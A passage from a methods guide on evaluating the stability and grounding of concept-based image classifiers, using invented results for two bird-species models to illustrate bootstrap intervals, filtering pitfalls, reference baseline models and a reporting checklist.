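Suppose five copies of model B have contrasts of 0.45, 0.38, 0.51, 0.42 and 0.49. Their average is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.052, so the standard error is $0.052/\sqrt5 = 0.023$. With only five values, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.52, more than twice as wide as the interval for the single copy. The evaluator can still conclude that the design learns grounded concepts, since even the lowest of the five contrasts is well above 0.20.

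A two-level bootstrap can include uncertainty from both the training runs and the choice of images. *SpiderNets* (2025), which studies models that predict how much fear an image causes, first resamples ten repetitions of training and then resamples images within each one. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) resamples only the test images and averages over the same training seeds each time. Its intervals therefore describe the average of those particular trained models and do not include variation from new seeds.

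### How excluding photographs changes the result

Some definitions of stability, including Nauta and Seifert's, apply only when the prediction stays the same. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, sets a similar condition. The table shows the invented results with this condition applied.

| Photographs included | Model A: number | Model A: Jaccard | Model B: number | Model B: Jaccard |
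|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.85 | 400 | 0.62 |
| Same species predicted | 360 | 0.87 | 300 | 0.72 |
| Different species predicted | 40 | 0.67 | 100 | 0.32 |

Using all photographs measures how similar the listed concepts remain after noise. If we use only photographs whose prediction stays the same, we measure how often the model lists the same concepts for the same prediction. Both measures are reasonable, but the second excludes a quarter of model B's photographs, where its concepts changed most, and reduces the gap between the models from 0.23 to 0.15.

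A model can even improve its filtered score by becoming less robust. Suppose a change to model B's class predictor makes noise alter the predicted species in 60 more photographs. The concept scores stay exactly as they were, and those 60 photographs have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.50. The filtered average is then

$$\frac{300\times0.72-60\times0.50}{240} = 0.775.$$

The score rises from 0.72 to 0.775 because the model makes more unstable predictions. The score for all photographs stays at 0.62.

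Filtering can also leave each model with different photographs. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation* (2023) uses 391 images for one network, the ones it classified correctly, and 385 for another. A difference of six images probably matters little. But filtering leaves 360 photographs for model A and 300 for model B, so a filtered comparison should use only the photographs left for both.

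The grounding test applies its own filter, keeping only photographs in which both models detect the concepts before any masking. The evaluator removed 100 photographs for this reason. Model B failed to detect the concepts in 90 of them and model A in 25, including 15 where both failed. Model B's contrast of 0.45 therefore describes only the concepts that model B detects, and model B misses visible concepts more often than model A does.

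### Reference models that expose a bad metric

A metric should give poor scores to models that are bad by design. The evaluator can check this with four reference models:

- **Constant concepts:** the model lists the same six concepts for every image.
- **Species lookup:** the model takes model A's predicted species and lists the concepts typical of that species.
- **Random weights:** the network has the same design as model A but no training.
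- **Random scores:** the model draws new concept scores at random for every image.

| Model | Accuracy, clean and noisy | Jaccard under noise | Jaccard with another species | Target-random contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant concepts | 2%, 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Species lookup | 75%, 69% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Random weights | 2%, 2% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Random scores | 2%, 2% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
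| Model A | 75%, 69% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 75%, 63% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The constant model predicts the same species for every photograph, so it is right for one species in 50. It keeps 100% of its accuracy under noise, so a report should give the accuracy itself as well as the share kept. Its Jaccard similarity is 1.00 for every photograph, so a bootstrap would return an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. André and colleagues warn that a zero-width interval is misleading because it hides the uncertainty about cases outside the sample.

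The lookup model's scores follow from model A's predictions. Noise leaves the predicted species, and therefore the concepts, unchanged in 90% of photographs. If the two species share half of their combined concepts whenever the prediction changes, the mean Jaccard similarity is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5 = 0.95$. The lookup model's concept accuracy on clean photographs, measured against class-level labels, would also be about 95% if it gets 16 of the 20 concepts right whenever it confuses two similar species.

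The scores for random weights are only illustrative, because they depend on the network and the threshold. Many untrained networks give similar outputs for all images, which makes their concepts look stable. The Jaccard similarity of 0.18 for random scores is the level expected by chance between two sets of six concepts drawn from 20.

Jaccard similarity under noise ranks three of the four reference models above both A and B. Comparing photographs of different species reveals the flaws in the constant model and the untrained network, but not in the lookup model. Only the contrast separates model B from all four reference models. Model A's results are close to the lookup model's, which is consistent with what the evaluator saw in the photographs of brown females.

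*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used a similar approach to test two popular stability measures for pixel-based explanations. The measures record the average and the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Both correctly gave a perfect score to explanations taken directly from a decision tree, a model whose exact reasoning is known, but they did not score random explanations as unstable. A metric that fails this simple test isn't reliable on real models, although passing it doesn't prove the metric is good.

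The evaluation also needs a reference model that should pass. A detector that receives only the pixels of the named part is grounded by design, so a contrast near zero would point to a mistake in the masks or the code. For a fuller check, the evaluator could use the image generator from Skirzyński and colleagues, which draws 7,680 different robots from nine body parts and has settings for how often parts occur together and how visible they are. The evaluator could train one detector on robots whose parts always occur together and another on robots whose parts vary independently, then check whether the contrast distinguishes the two detectors.

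### A minimal reporting table

Schlinge and colleagues use 22 metrics for prototype models, and report changes in the prototypes separately from changes in the predicted class. Their metrics of prototype quality include only the five most active prototypes in each image, because an explanation usually shows only a few. The table below also separates prototype changes from class changes, but it uses fewer measures because a reader doesn't need them all. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for one trained copy of the model.

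| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean and noisy | 75%, 69% | 75%, 63% |
| Fall in accuracy, in points | 6 (3 to 9) | 12 (8 to 16) |
| Photographs with a changed species | 10% | 25% |
| Jaccard, all photographs | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) | 0.62 (0.59 to 0.65) |
| Jaccard, same species predicted | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Original concepts kept | 91% | 75% |
| New concepts in the noisy explanation | 8% | 23% |
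| Jaccard with another species | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Jaccard with a blank grey image | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Target drop | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Target-random contrast | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) | 0.45 (0.42 to 0.48) |
| Target-unrelated contrast | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Concepts with a contrast of at least 0.20 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Lowest and highest contrast in five training runs | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.38, 0.51 |

The report should also state the claim and its limits, the type of concept labels, the thresholds, and how many photographs were excluded and why. It should give the settings and visibility check results for the distortions, and the size, fill and choice of control regions for the masks.

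### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts for a photograph and a blank image are nearly the same | The scores hardly depend on the image | Overlap between photographs of different species |
| Two runs on the same unaltered image give different concepts | A random crop or another random step is still switched on | Repeat runs with all random steps switched off |
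| Concepts are stable under noise but don't respond to masks | The model infers concepts from the species | Birds that lack a concept typical of their species |
| Target and random masks cause equally large drops | The patch itself disturbs the network | A different fill, or a smaller mask |
| The contrast is high with random masks but low with unrelated parts | The model finds the concept on another body part | The effect of masking each part on every concept |
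| One concept has a much lower contrast than the others | Evidence is still visible, or the mask is in the wrong place | The masked photographs, by eye |
| The active set is almost empty, but the order of the scores is unchanged | The distortion lowered all the scores together | The number of active concepts and the raw scores |
| The species changes but the concept scores do not | The image is close to a class boundary, or information bypasses the scores | The margin between species, and any concept vectors |
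| Stability rises when photographs with changed predictions are left out | The concepts change mainly when the prediction does | Results for all photographs, and the number left out |
| The confidence interval has zero width | Every photograph gives the same result | A stronger distortion, and the constant model's score |
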